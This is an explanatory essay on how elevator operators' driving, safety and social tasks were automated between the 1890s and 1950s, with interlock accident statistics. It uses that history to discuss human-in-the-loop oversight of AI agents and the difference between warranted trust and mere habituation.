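# How elevators without operators won acceptance, and what that implies for removing humans from AI loops

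## What did elevator operators do, and what does it mean to take a human out of a loop?

An elevator operator, also called an attendant, rides in an elevator car and runs it for the passengers. In the first half of the twentieth century almost every busy elevator in an American office building, hotel or department store had one. The job has nearly vanished since. Engineers built cars that passengers could run by pressing buttons, owners installed them, and people stopped expecting to find somebody at the controls.

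*The Evolution of Elevators*, a short history by Nichols, an engineer at the Otis company, traces the passenger elevator to a brake that Elisha Otis invented in 1852. The brake grips the guide rails if the hoisting rope fails. A Manhattan department store installed the first safe commercial passenger elevator in 1857. Steam powered the early elevators, followed by pressurized water and, from the 1890s, electric motors.

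When people worry about leaving a machine to run itself, someone usually points out that earlier generations worried about elevators without operators. Gizmodo, for example, compared the early reaction to "driverless" elevators with present unease about driverless cars. One can make the same comparison with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Whether the comparison is a good one depends partly on what elevator operators did.

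### A trip in 1915

A twenty-floor office building in 1915 might have a bank of six elevators. A starter in the lobby manages the operators and sends the cars off at regular intervals. When a passenger on the twelfth floor presses a button in the corridor to go down, the button lights a lamp but doesn't move a car.

In Elevator World's *Elevator Car Equipment in the Early 20th Century*, the historian Lee Gray uses a 1913 equipment catalogue to explain how a lamp signalled calls to operators. The lamp flashes in the first car approaching in the right direction, a floor and a half before the landing. The operator has to notice the flash, work out where the car is, and stop at the second landing from there. The catalogue mentions machines that ran at 600 feet a minute, or ten feet a second. If the floors are twelve feet apart, a car at that speed would reach the landing less than two seconds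 after the flash. An operator whose car is full can throw a switch that passes the call to the next car.

To stop the car, the operator returned a lever to its central position. Swingle (1910), in *Elevators, Hydraulic & Electric*, a handbook for engineers and operators, warned that centring the lever too quickly on a fast hydraulic car would stop it with a jerk. An operator who centred it too late overshot and had to creep back, which meant extra starts. Swingle reprinted an estimate that each start of a 30-horsepower car cost just over a third of a cent in electricity. Reversing in a hurry was worse, because on some older controllers, throwing the switch to "down" while the motor was still turning "up" put almost double the normal voltage across the motor and could burn it out if the fuses did not melt first. The 1913 catalogue offered a recorder that logged trips and mileage, so that an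 owner could compare how much travel each operator had wasted on bad stops.

The undated company history *Otis Elevator Company* says that operators before 1924 tried to judge "blurred floor numbers" while answering flashing signals. It also says that cars that stopped themselves could do so accurately from twice the speed that manual operation allowed. Otis was selling the replacement for manual operation, so the factor of two may be exaggerated, but the two-second arithmetic suggests that the operators' difficulty was real.

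Once the car is level with the landing, the operator opens the doors. The passenger steps in and names a floor. The operator checks the load, shuts the doors and moves the lever. Written rules for this part of the job still exist because a few manual cars are still in use. *Operation of Non-Automatic Elevators*, from the Massachusetts Board of Elevator Regulations (text dated 2018), requires the operator to close and lock the landing door before starting, stop at the landing before opening the door again, keep the load within the car's capacity, and let nobody on or off while the car is moving. If the car stops suddenly, the operator shuts off the power, calls the person in charge, keeps calm and tells the passengers that they are safer inside than climbing out. Applicants for the state's licence must be at least 18 and pass a practical examination.

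A passenger in 1915 could not count on having the careful attendant the rulebook described, and the operator may have had no training at all. Oakes and Dickinson (1921), in *Results of a Survey of Elevator Interlocks*, reported on inspections that the US Bureau of Standards made in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in 1918 and 1919. They wrote that operators in busy buildings with no regular elevator maintenance received definite instructions "only in very exceptional cases", and they thought such buildings held most of the elevators in almost any city. Some cities did examine and license operators, though some of them waived the requirement during the First World War.

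Operators also called out floors, and in department stores they called out what was for sale on each. In 1925 Otis engineers designed a system around this, as Gray recounts in the first part of Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. The car stopped at every floor by itself, while the operator worked the doors and announced the merchandise. In apartment houses the operator learned who lived where. A property executive quoted in The New York Sun's *Today’s Elevator Operators May Do More Than Just Push Buttons* says attendants are "privy to who comes home, when, and in what condition". The same article credits operators with getting New Yorkers used to riding elevators around 1900.

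Not everybody valued the operator's company. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray quotes a 1926 magazine article that recommended the automatic elevator to apartment-house owners because it "never loafs in the hallways" and never forgets to stop at a floor.

### Driving, safeguarding and social tasks

These duties fall into three groups, and the history is much easier to follow if one keeps them apart.

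| Group | What the operator did | What a bad operator caused |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Started the car, judged its speed, stopped level with the floor, decided which calls to answer | Jerks, overshoots, long waits |
| Safeguarding | Worked the doors, limited the load, kept people clear of the moving car, stopped it in an emergency | Falls into the shaft, crushing between car and landing |
| Social | Announced floors, gave directions, watched who came in, calmed passengers when the car stalled | Lost visitors, unnoticed strangers, panic |

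These groups overlap. Levelling is a driving task, but it also affects safety because people trip when a car stops an inch or two off the floor. Watching who comes in protects the building, but it is grouped here with the social tasks because it depended on knowing faces. Calming passengers in a stalled car is a social task that also serves safety, since a frightened passenger may try to climb out.

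The table doesn't include keeping the car from falling because that was not the operator's job. By 1910, on Swingle's account, speed governors and rail clamps did it. Switches at the top and bottom of the shaft also stopped the car even if the operator left the lever at full speed. So a passenger in 1915 who felt safer with a uniformed attendant aboard was already relying on automatic devices to prevent a fall, probably the accident people dreaded most, while the attendant mainly guarded the doorway.

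### An outline of dates

Machines took over the operator's tasks bit by bit. Push-button elevators appeared in the 1890s (Nichols dates the first buttons to 1892), first in private houses and then in small apartment buildings. Fast elevators in tall buildings began to stop automatically in the mid-1920s, though at first an operator still rode along to start the car. New York's operators went on strike in 1945, keeping 1.5 million office workers from their jobs, according to a popular account in Gizmodo. Self-service elevators spread through office buildings in the 1950s. The occupation all but disappeared during the 1960s, although a few attendants still work in historic buildings and elsewhere.

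Sources disagree about which elevator was the first without an operator. Nichols names a 1950 installation in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. It cannot literally have been the first, because people had been running push-button elevators in their homes for half a century, and Otis engineers applied in May 1925 for patents on a system of several cars that passengers ran entirely by themselves. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* dates the "modern" operatorless elevator to about 1953. The word "modern" probably explains the disagreement, since the change in the early 1950s was that strangers were left to run the cars of a large, crowded office building.

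### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Engineers call a machine's repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a loop, and they describe automation by what role, if any, a person has in it.

With a *human in the loop*, an action takes effect only after a person approves it. Elevators with signal control worked this way in the mid-1920s. The car stopped by itself at every floor where somebody had pressed a button, but it did not leave until the operator moved the starting lever. An AI programming agent works the same way if it displays each command and waits for the programmer to click "approve" before running it.

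With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. For example, the elevators in New York's deepest subway stations have run automatically since the 1970s, but attendants have continued to ride in them. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* describes the protests that followed when the transit authority planned to reassign two dozen of them. An AI agent works this way when it edits a long list of files without pausing while an engineer watches the log and can stop it.

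*Fully automatic* operation means nobody has the job of approving or watching. The passenger-run system of 1925 used collective control, which stores everyone's calls and answers them in floor order, so strangers can share a trip without an operator to sort out their requests. An AI agent is also fully automatic when its user turns on auto-approval, which lets it act without asking each time, and leaves it unattended.

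The 1915 operator fits none of these, because the operator did the work directly, like a programmer who types every command by hand, rather than approving a machine's proposals or monitoring its progress. Moving from manual control to being "in the loop" is already a large step.

A single elevator or agent can also fall into more than one category. The signal-control car stopped automatically, but a person had to start it. The category could also change with the time of day. Gray describes a "dual control" elevator with a throw-over switch, which an operator ran during the morning, noon and evening rushes and passengers ran the rest of the time. Asking whether there is a human in the loop therefore requires specifying the task and the time.

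A fully automatic elevator can still let a person intervene. In the 1925 design, passengers could stop the car by pressing a safety switch next to the floor buttons, although nobody had hired or trained them to judge when to do so.

### Two ways of getting used to a machine

People now ride elevators without operators and think nothing of it. Arguments that compare AI to elevators tend to start from this fact and conclude that the public will also get used to AI systems without a human in the loop. "Getting used to" something can mean two quite different things.

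*Warranted acceptance* is acceptance based on evidence that would have looked different if the machine had been unsafe. *Habituation* is the fading of fear or attention through repetition, whether or not the machine is safe.

Some invented numbers show how much these can differ. Suppose one elevator design kills a passenger once in ten million rides and another once in a million. An office worker who rides ten times a day, 250 days a year, for twenty years takes 50,000 rides. The chance of surviving them all is 99.5 per cent on the better design and about 95 per cent on the worse one. The worker will very probably retire relaxed about elevators either way, so that calm is almost no evidence of which design the building had. An inspector with a whole city's accident reports, covering a billion rides, would find about a hundred deaths with the better design and about a thousand with the worse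 one, and could easily tell them apart.

Hardly anyone examines an elevator brake in person, so the worker can reasonably rely on the inspector and others who do, provided that they would have responded to bad numbers by closing elevators, raising insurance premiums or putting the operators back. Anyone who uses the elevator as a precedent needs to find out who was tracking safety and what bad numbers would have changed, not just how calm the riders became. If nobody was tracking safety and bad numbers would have changed nothing, the precedent shows only that people adapt, and they would have adapted to a worse machine too.

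Repetition makes people less attentive as well as less afraid, which matters when a person is supposed to catch problems. Someone who has approved four hundred harmless commands from an AI agent is likely to read the next one less closely. An elevator operator on the four-hundredth trip of the week had much the same problem, which is presumably why the Massachusetts Board of Elevator Regulations still includes "Keep your mind on your work" among its instructions on doors and levers.

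## How were the operator's tasks automated?

Push-button control began as a substitute for the rope that operators pulled to start and stop hydraulic elevators in the 1880s. The rope worked the water valve. John Clark, a Boston engineer, thought it ugly and too hard to pull, and in August 1886 he applied for a patent on a pair of electric buttons to work the valve instead. As Gray describes in Elevator World, the rider pressed one button to go up or the other to go down, held it for the whole trip, and let go at the right floor. This took less strength than the rope but just as much judgement, since the car stopped wherever the rider released the button.

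In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington, D.C., designed an elevator car that stopped by itself. It had a button for every floor, and the passenger had to press only once. An endless metal band moved in step with the car over a shorter path. When a cam on the band reached the switch for the chosen floor, it cut the circuit and the car stopped. Coyle also put a call button on every landing. A switch in the car floor disabled those buttons while someone was standing on it, so nobody on a landing could call away an occupied car. But the car could serve only one passenger, or one party, at a time.

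Cyprien Mailloux, a prominent electrical engineer, worried about careless riders. His 1895 design put a notice at each landing warning that the elevator would not work unless all the landing doors were closed. An arrow showed where the car had stopped with its door open, and a waiting passenger could press that floor's button to sound an alarm there.

John Ihlder designed the version that Otis sold widely. Gray describes Ihlder's 1897 "floor controller" in Elevator World. A chain from the motor shaft turned a drum with a spiral metal strip on its face, so the drum's position always matched the car's. Each floor button had its own contact pressing on the strip. As the car arrived, a gap in the strip reached the contact for the chosen floor and broke the circuit. Ihlder also made the car slow down automatically before it stopped. A full car has more momentum than an empty one and slides further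 after the power goes off, but at low speed both stop in nearly the same place.

In 1902, Otis advertised its push-button elevator as so simple that a child could run it, with a drawing of a small girl on tiptoe reaching for the button. That year a committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that gave awards for inventions, went to see one and tried every combination of events it could think of. The committee explained in its report that "a great deal can be left to the discretion of the operator" when there is an attendant in the car. Automation was hard because the designers instead had to work out beforehand what the machine should do in each situation that an unskilled rider might create.

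Even so, passengers had plenty to do. In his history of traffic control for Elevator World, Gray counts eight steps in a trip on an early automatic elevator:

1. Press the button on the landing.
2. Open the shaft door and the car door.
3. Step in.
4. Close both doors.
5. Press the button for a floor.
6. Open both doors on arrival.
7. Step out.
8. Close both doors again.

Half of these steps involve opening or closing doors, which an operator would have done. The last step was the easiest to forget because it didn't help the person doing it. On Ihlder's elevator an open door broke the circuit, so one forgetful passenger could stop the elevator for everyone else in the building.

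### Stopping level with the floor

Early automatic cars stopped level reliably only at fairly low speeds, which were acceptable in a house but too slow for a skyscraper. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* describes two problems. The car had to slow to about 15 feet a minute as it neared the landing, and then it had to stop level, inching back if it went past. In 1903 Harold Rowntree patented a way to slow the car by switching from the main motor to a slow auxiliary one. In 1913 August Sundh patented a controller that detected an overshoot and reversed the car.

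The slow approach keeps a small braking delay from causing a large stopping error. At 15 feet a minute a car moves three inches a second, so if the brake acts a tenth of a second late, the car stops about a third of an inch from its intended position. At 600 feet a minute, the same delay causes an error of a foot.

Otis developed its own self-levelling machine in 1915, according to Otis' *Company Centenary*, and supplied it for US Navy mine-layers and then for Army bases. Self-levelling passenger elevators followed in the early 1920s. One from 1929 still runs in London, and Elevator World's *The Royal Institution’s Micro Leveling Elevator* explains how the type works. The main machine carries the car at full speed and stops it near the landing. A small, slow motor then takes over. A switch on the car has two rollers that run against metal cams in the shaft. If the car is too high or too low,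 one roller moves aside and closes a contact, and the small motor drives the car back towards the floor. When the car is level, both contacts are open and the motor is off. The switch keeps working after the car has stopped, so if the ropes stretch as people get in, the car creeps back up to the landing.

Levelling meant that the operator no longer had to judge distance precisely. Somebody still had to choose the stops, and for a while engineers split that task between operator and machine too. *Elevator Traffic Jams*, a 1927 newspaper article that draws on the New York Times, describes a new building on Broad Street in Manhattan where the operator registered each floor on a control board. When the car came within range of that floor, a light flashed, the operator disengaged the lever, and the car stopped itself.

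### One design, with and without an operator

David Lindquist, Otis's chief engineer, and his colleagues Edward Dunn and David Larson went further in 1925, according to Gray's Elevator World account of their patents. Their February application was for signal control, under which the operator still had to start the car, work the doors and press floor buttons for passengers.

The engineers still gave the operator a panel full of switches. One ran the car at half speed, which helped keep the cars evenly spaced, and another skipped the remaining stops when the car was full. A handwheel reversed the direction. A switch behind glass let the car run with its doors open in a fire. Gray reads these controls as a sign that the engineers were reluctant to take the operator out of a fast car in a large building.

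In May they filed for the version without an operator. Most of the machinery was the same, but the panel now had only floor buttons, a safety switch and a direction switch. Office towers did not get such elevators for another quarter of a century.

Both versions needed an accurate record of the car's position. Ihlder's drum had counted turns of the motor, which works if the rope winds onto a winding drum. The faster traction machines move the car by friction between the ropes and a wheel, and the ropes can slip or stretch. The Otis team therefore fixed steel tapes to the top and bottom of the car that turned the selector directly.

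Methods of automating elevators spread between apartment houses and office towers. Popular Science reported in April 1931 that signal control had grown out of slow elevators without operators in apartment buildings, and that its first New York installation was in the Standard Oil Building about six years earlier. Otis's salesmen used "signal control" and "collective control" almost interchangeably in their advertising. *Article 14. Elevators* of New York City's building code is stricter, reserving "signal operation" for cars that only a switch or button inside the car can start.

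Quieter buildings used collective control, the version that passengers ran themselves. If a car answered a call and nobody opened the door within a few seconds, the car left for the next call. In an apartment house, the owner could have the idle car wait at the top of the shaft in the morning, when residents were coming down, and at the ground floor in the evening. A second car began answering calls only after a certain number had built up.

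The main difference between the two products was their doors. Signal-control cars had power doors, which began to open a few inches before the landing, and the operator closed them with a lever. On collective-control cars, passengers pulled the doors open and shut by hand and went through the same eight steps as before, although power doors were already on the market. Gray suggests that Otis may have thought power doors unsafe with no operator present. That seems right, because somebody had to look before closing a power door in the 1920s.

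Even with automatic stops, Otis told owners of busy buildings to employ full-time attendants to prevent overcrowding and get people on and off promptly. The same passage of its undated advertisement, *Otis Elevator Company*, promised service "independent of the attendant's ability or alertness."

An owner who wanted an operator only for the rush hours could buy dual control, which had a throw-over switch. Under New York City's definition, once the switch was thrown, only the operator could start the car, and the landing buttons just registered stops or signalled to the operator. Gray calls dual control a stopgap. An ordinary push-button car could handle only one request at a time, so at rush hour it needed someone aboard who could listen to several passengers name their floors and stop at them in a sensible order. Later, when collective control could put the stops in order, Otis still sold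 an "Optional-Attendant" feature, which *Otis Elevator Company* recommended to apartment houses that liked a personal touch by day and wanted to save on wages at night.

### Five passengers, one car

Suppose a seven-storey building has one elevator, standing at floor 1. Two people are waiting there, one going to floor 4 and one to floor 7. Someone on 5 wants to go up to 7. Someone on 6 and someone on 3 want to go down to 1.

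The oldest push-button systems used what New York City's code calls single automatic operation. Once anyone has pressed a button, every other button is dead until the car has finished that job. If the five passengers ride alone and in the order just given, the car travels as follows:

| Passenger | Route of the car | Floors travelled |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| From 1 to 7 | Back to 1, then up to 7 | 9 |
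| From 5 to 7 | Down to 5, then up to 7 | 4 |
| From 6 to 1 | Down to 6, then down to 1 | 6 |
| From 3 to 1 | Up to 3, then down to 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **26** |

The car is empty for eight of those 26 floors. The order of trips depends on luck, because the system has no queue and the next trip goes to whoever presses first after the car comes free. Even the best order takes 22 floors. If the two people in the lobby share the car, and the one going to floor 7 presses the button at floor 4 before anyone else does, the total falls to 20.

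With collective control, the car stores all five requests. It goes up from 1, lets a passenger out at 4, picks one up at 5, and lets two out at 7. On the way down it picks up the passengers at 6 and 3 and takes them to 1. It travels 12 floors in total, six up and six down.

The car passes floors 3 and 6 on the way up without stopping, because the people there have pressed "down". New York City's code also covers a cheaper, "non-selective" elevator, which has a single button on each landing and stops for every call as it reaches that floor. That car would also travel 12 floors, but it would pick up the passenger on 3 on the way up, so that passenger would ride ten floors to make a two-floor trip.

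The gap widens in a tall building. According to a 1957 thesis quoted in Elevator World's *Elevator Passenger Transfer Time Study*, a car's capacity to handle traffic is inversely proportional to its round-trip time. Suppose twelve office workers are waiting in a lobby, one for each floor from 9 to 20. A car that takes them one at a time, returning to the lobby after each trip, travels 324 floors, while a car that takes all twelve together travels 38. With twelve-foot storeys, a speed of 600 feet a minute and ten seconds for each stop, the separate trips take about ten and a half minutes and the shared trip takes about three. Real push-button cars of the early period were slower, and their passengers had to struggle with the doors. A tower with several hundred people arriving in half an hour could not have used them.

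### What the 1950 elevators added

Collective control solved the problem of sorting calls in 1925, but office towers kept their operators. Large buildings also needed a way to coordinate their cars at rush hour and to close the doors on crowds without hurting anyone.

Before automation, people coordinated the elevators. *Elevator Traffic Jams* describes a Manhattan building where the elevators ran on seven different schedules a day, based on graphs of when the occupants moved about. In another building, on lower Broadway, a synchronizing clock sent a car up every thirty seconds, and coloured lights signalled the operators to hurry or slow down. Elsewhere, a dispatcher in a back office sent out instructions using a board of bulbs that showed the position of every car.

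Otis's Autotronic system did this work with relays and electronics. Time's *Goods & Services* reported on an Otis installation of this kind at an insurance company in Evanston, Illinois. Its controls favored up trips in the morning and down trips at quitting time. Otis told the magazine that self-service cars had become practical in busy office buildings for the first time. The system cost only 2½ per cent more to install than cars with operators, a small difference compared with operators' wages. In 1927 an Otis engineer had estimated that operators for two apartment-house elevators running day and night cost about $4,000 a year.

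The idea of coordinating cars was older than Autotronic. The May 1925 design already let one car do most of the work in quiet periods and brought in others as demand rose. *Control system for a group of elevators*, a 1930s American patent for cars started by an operator, was meant to eliminate long round trips to collect one or two people. Autotronic's advance was to change the plan for the whole group with the time of day, without operators in the cars.

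Sources disagree about when Otis introduced Autotronic. Otis' *Our history* gives 1950 and the eleven-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas, which Nichols also names. Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* gives late 1952. The earlier date is almost certainly correct, because the California Company Building in New Orleans opened with four Autotronic cars in October 1950, a few months after the building in Dallas (Southeastern Architectural Archive, *The Autotronic Elevator*, 2011). The 1952 date may reflect when Otis began to advertise the system heavily. In the New Orleans building, when one car left the first floor, another started down from the top to replace it.

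The doors had taken longer to automate safely, because the power-operated sliding doors that spread in the 1920s could hit people. *Door Reversal Devices* describes the remedies. In 1929 two Westinghouse engineers applied for a patent on a light beam across the entrance. When a passenger broke the beam, the doors stayed open, or reopened if they had started to close. Visitors to the RCA Building in New York could see the beams working in 1933. Later in the decade another inventor adapted for elevators the rubber edge used on subway doors, which reversed the door after it touched someone.

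To make elevator doors reverse before they touched anyone, Otis engineers William Bruns and Samuel Davis ran a metal antenna down the leading edge of the car door, from shoulder height to the floor, and connected it to a row of electronic tubes. The tubes produced an electric field around the edges of both doors. When a body came within about four inches, the doors stopped and reversed. In their patent, issued in 1952, Bruns and Davis explained why the device was needed. An attendant who starts the car also "acts as a guard" and keeps the closing door from hitting anyone, but no one does that job when passengers start the car themselves.

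Sensing doors also took over the attendant's job of telling passengers to hurry up. In a Hong Kong advertisement, Otis (1960) repeated its 1950 announcement of the electronic door and explained how it sped up traffic. The doors stayed open just long enough for one person to pass and then started to close, which made the others "step livelier". Otis could risk closing the doors on people because they kept reversing for as long as anyone was in the way and would not hit them.

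Operators had also judged by eye when a car was full. If a car filled up at the tenth floor on its way down, the operator skipped the remaining calls and went straight to the lobby. An automatic car without a load sensor would stop for every call, even with no room for more passengers. Manufacturers tried weighing the load, but Charles Lerch, a Chicago elevator engineer, objected that passengers vary too much in weight and that the weighing mechanisms were hard to keep accurate. In a patent issued in 1955, which Gray discusses in Elevator World, Lerch proposed a floor made of square panels on springs, with a small switch under each. When people were standing on most of the panels, the car would skip further calls. Lerch also invented a sign above the entrance that flashed "OUT" when somebody was about to get off, so that people waiting would stand clear. A twelve-storey building in San Antonio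 installed the sign in 1954.

### Operators on television

In May 1950, a few months before the New Orleans building opened, Otis construction supervisor Joshua Shirley applied for a patent on a different system, which kept the operators but moved them out of the cars to a console, preferably on the ground floor. Shirley had spent decades installing elevators and thought that operatorless cars were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He also disliked giving up passenger space to an operator.

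Each car would have a two-way speaker and a television camera pointed at its entrance. The person at the console would watch the passengers get in, ask where they were going, press the buttons for them and send the car off. Shirley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the idea had come to him at a hobby show, where visitors could see themselves on monitors.

The plan preserves nearly everything an operator did by watching and speaking, but it demands too much attention from one person. If a bank sends off a car every thirty seconds, like the one on lower Broadway, and ten people board each car, the person at the console has three seconds to hear each destination and press its button, with no time left to watch the doors. Hiring one console operator per car would solve that, but the owner would then save only some floor space and would still pay the same wages.

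### Which tasks went, and which stayed

By the mid-1950s engineers had an automatic substitute for almost all the driving and for much of the work at the doorway.

| Step | What the operator no longer had to do | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Floor buttons and the floor controller, 1891–1902 | Start the car and stop it at the chosen floor, in quiet buildings | Working the doors; taking turns with the car |
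| Automatic levelling, early 1920s | Judge the stopping distance and inch back after an overshoot | Choosing the stops; working the doors |
| Signal control, 1924–25 | Watch for call signals and decide where to stop | Starting the car, closing the doors, controlling crowds |
| Collective control, 1925 | Start the car and put strangers' requests in order | Working the doors by hand; coping with rush hours |
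| Group dispatching, 1950 | Follow the starter's signals and keep to a schedule | Dealing with breakdowns |
| Doors that sense people, 1930s–1950 | Look before closing the doors and hurry passengers along | Helping anyone who fell or got stuck |
| Load sensing, by the 1950s | Pass landings when the car was full | Persuading someone to get out of an overloaded car |

None of these devices replaced the operator in recognizing strangers in the lobby or calming frightened passengers between floors. Recorded voices, which Westinghouse and Otis introduced in 1954 and 1955, took over the announcements and a little of the reassurance.

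Owners did not always use the automation they had paid for. In 1954 The New Yorker, quoted in Gray's *Talking Elevators* (Elevator World), reported that most of the elevators being installed in New York's big new buildings could run automatically, but that operators would keep running them until the owners decided tenants were brave enough to press the buttons themselves.

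## Did automatic safety devices make elevators safer?

Automatic safety devices spread through elevators that still had operators, decades before owners trusted office workers to run the cars. They almost certainly saved lives. The best evidence is for the interlock, which stops the car from leaving a landing unless the landing door is locked, and keeps that door locked when the car is elsewhere. But hardly anyone seems to have collected figures showing whether elevators became safer or more dangerous when the operators left.

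Early in the twentieth century, most people killed in elevator accidents died at the landing door. Oakes and Dickinson gathered coroners' records from two big cities for their 1921 study. In Manhattan, elevator accidents killed 721 people between 1907 and 1918. Of these, 292 fell down the shaft, and moving cars crushed 335 against the sill or the door frame. The other 94 died from all other causes, including broken cables and falling cars. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, elevator accidents killed 401 people between 1904 and early 1916, and falling elevators killed only 24 of them.

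Operators could not prevent many of these deaths, because they could watch only the doorway where the car was standing. In 1906 Frank Parkhurst was waiting on the seventh floor of Chicago's Reliance Building and stepped through half-open shaft doors while the car was at the sixth floor. He fell ten feet onto its roof and rolled off the side, and the car crushed him against the wall. The operator stopped as soon as he heard the shouts, but Parkhurst died without regaining consciousness. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920* (2019) takes these details from a newspaper. The coroner's office recorded only that Parkhurst had tried to board before the gates closed, and that the elevator had crushed him against the floor. A clerk could have listed his death as a fall or as a crushing, so the split between those two causes is less reliable than their total.

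### How an interlock works

An interlock holds the car still while the landing door is open or unlocked, and keeps the door locked while the car is away. A door contact is a switch that breaks the control circuit when the door opens, so it only prevents the car from starting with the door open. With only a contact, an ordinary latch is all that keeps the door shut once the car has gone. Inspectors from the Bureau of Standards tried several hundred of these latches and found 30 per cent out of order. Some had worn out or come loose, and others were so badly designed that a door closed quickly would bounce open before the latch caught.

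A contact therefore protects a passenger who is still stepping aboard when the operator moves the lever, but not someone who pulls open a badly latched door on the ninth floor and falls down the shaft because the car is on the second. Such falls were common enough that Oakes and Dickinson wanted a solid lock in every interlock.

Some interlocks were entirely mechanical. Gray's *The M-C-K Automatic Safety* describes one that a firm in Peoria, Illinois, sold in the 1910s and 1920s. When the operator centred the lever to stop, a cam on the car moved outwards. If the car was close enough to the landing, the cam met a roller in the shaft and unlocked the gate. Opening the gate then pushed a rod that brought two arms down on either side of the lever, so the operator could not move it until the gate was shut again.

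In its 1924 catalogue, the firm listed about 750 buildings in 130 cities and told owners that a safety lock had to "compel the operator" and leave nothing to the operator's judgement. The idea was already old. Gray dates the first interlock patent to 1859, more than thirty years before push-button elevators. But owners were slow to buy interlocks where the law did not require them. New York City had no such law when the Bureau's inspectors visited in 1918 and 1919, and in the uptown blocks they surveyed, only 229 of 3,043 landings had an interlock or even a contact.

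### How many deaths could interlocks have prevented?

Oakes and Dickinson attributed 73.8 per cent of deaths among the public, and 54 per cent among industrial workers, to the lack of an interlock with a solid lock. Their abstract wrongly gives the first figure as the share of all fatal accidents. They call the 73.8 per cent figure a weighted average of several tables, but it matches only one, which they compiled from newspaper reports of 1913 to 1918. In that table, 300 of the 407 members of the public who died had fallen into the shaft or been caught at the door.

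Including the workers in the same newspaper reports lowers the share to about 60 per cent of 978 deaths. The coroners' figures are 80 per cent in Cook County and 87 per cent in Manhattan. The abstract's figure falls between the newspaper share and the coroners' figures and matches neither.

The coroners' figures are more trustworthy than the newspaper reports, which came from clipping bureaus, businesses that cut out articles on subjects their clients requested. Elevator World's *Elevator Accidents 1870-1920 Statistics* calls this method thorough but "decidedly unscientific". The clippings contain about one and a half injuries for every death among industrial workers, while New York State's records for 1914–15 contain twelve and Massachusetts's records for 1913–17 contain thirty-nine. Newspapers evidently left out most nonfatal injuries, such as crushed feet, and may have missed some deaths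 in obscure factories.

All these percentages are upper limits on what interlocks could have achieved, because Oakes and Dickinson counted every death at a landing door as one that a good interlock would have prevented. They did not investigate each death, and their own inspectors found many interlocks that did not work.

Philadelphia provides a more direct test because the city required interlocks on passenger elevators but not on freight elevators. In 1918, freight elevators there killed 19 people and passenger elevators killed four. Only one of those four was a passenger, and the others were operators or mechanics.

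Some of that gap would have existed without interlocks. Freight elevators were often open platforms, and workers jumped on and off them while they moved. Oakes and Dickinson gave no count of trips and no figure for deaths before Philadelphia's law, and a single good year could be luck. The Philadelphia result would be fairly weak evidence on its own, but it is more convincing because interlocks work in such a simple way, by keeping the door locked so that people can't fall through it.

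### Interlocks that were broken or switched off

Many interlocks stopped working. The Bureau's inspectors sorted buildings by how heavily people used the elevators and whether anyone maintained them regularly. For heavily used buildings, the table shows the number of landings where the interlock or contact had failed, out of all the landings that had one.

| Place | Regular maintenance | No regular maintenance |
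|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, outside its largest cities | 10 of 149 | 36 of 313 |
| New Jersey | 19 of 845 | 53 of 350 |
| Philadelphia | 9 of 404 | 57 of 99 |
| New York City | 2 of 1,926 (downtown) | 50 of 229 (uptown, with few exceptions) |
| **Total** | **40 of 3,324** | **196 of 991** |

About one in eighty devices had failed in the maintained buildings, and about one in five in the others. Heavy use mattered as well as neglect, since only 2 of 95 devices had failed in lightly used buildings, which also got little care.

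The worst result came from Philadelphia, where 29 of the 57 failures were in a single group of buildings that the city's inspector had apparently overlooked. Oakes and Dickinson left that group out of their final figures because they considered it unrepresentative, but it is still useful evidence of what happened to compulsory interlocks when nobody checked them.

People also switched interlocks off. Cars with interlocks usually had an emergency release, a switch that disabled them. Oakes and Dickinson thought every such car needed one in case of fire, panic, or a fault in the door circuit that stranded the car between floors. Installers generally wired the door contacts in series, so one bad contact could stop the car. Suppose a contact on the seventh floor of a twelve-storey building fails during the morning rush. The operator throws the switch and the car runs again, but now it can leave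 any of the twelve landings with the door open. If nobody turns the switch back, it can stay that way for weeks or months.

To find out how often this happened, the Bureau inspected 43 elevators in uptown New York, serving 504 landings. The interlocks were working at 225 landings. At 131, someone had thrown the switch or disconnected the system because of an electrical or mechanical breakdown. At the other 148, someone had turned off the interlock with the switch although nothing was wrong.

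The switches were cheap push-buttons, mostly without a glass cover, so switches in other buildings may have been left on less often. The inspectors did not record why people had left them on. Some operators probably found the interlocks a nuisance, and others may have forgotten to reset the switch after a repair. The contacts on car gates in the same part of the city were no better. Of the 22 that the inspectors found, ten worked, five were broken, and someone had tied up or plugged the other seven.

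Oakes and Dickinson proposed a release that worked only while the operator held it. A spring would return it to normal, and it would be hard to wedge in place. An operator could still use it to get passengers out of a burning building, but probably wouldn't want to hold it down all day. Such switches already existed, but the inspectors seldom saw them where the law did not require them.

### The gap in the record, and the risk today

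Elevator World noted in 2019 that accidents still needed investigating for the years between 1920 and 1970, when interlocks became compulsory in many places and operators left the cars. No known accident series covers the whole period, and there is no known comparison of deaths per trip with and without an operator. Insurers may have had the figures, since one of the largest casualty companies gave the Bureau of Standards a list of every tripping accident in 1919 on the elevators it insured. Surprisingly, the list showed that more people tripped when the car was within three inches of the landing than when it was further away.

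Death counts can't show whether elevators became safer unless we also know how many elevators or trips there were. Chicago's elevator deaths rose from 13 a year in the 1880s to 17 a year in 1901–05, but the number of elevators was growing too, so each ride may have become safer.

Modern figures are better, though still rough. *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators and Escalators* (McCann and Zaleski, 2006) estimates that elevators killed about 26 people a year in the United States between 1992 and 2003, of whom fourteen were working on or near elevators and twelve were passengers. *Deaths and Injuries Involving Elevators or Escalators in Construction* (Dong, Wang and Katz, 2018) found that such deaths among construction workers doubled between 2003 and 2016, but its figures include hoists and aerial lifts, so they can't be used to extend the earlier series.

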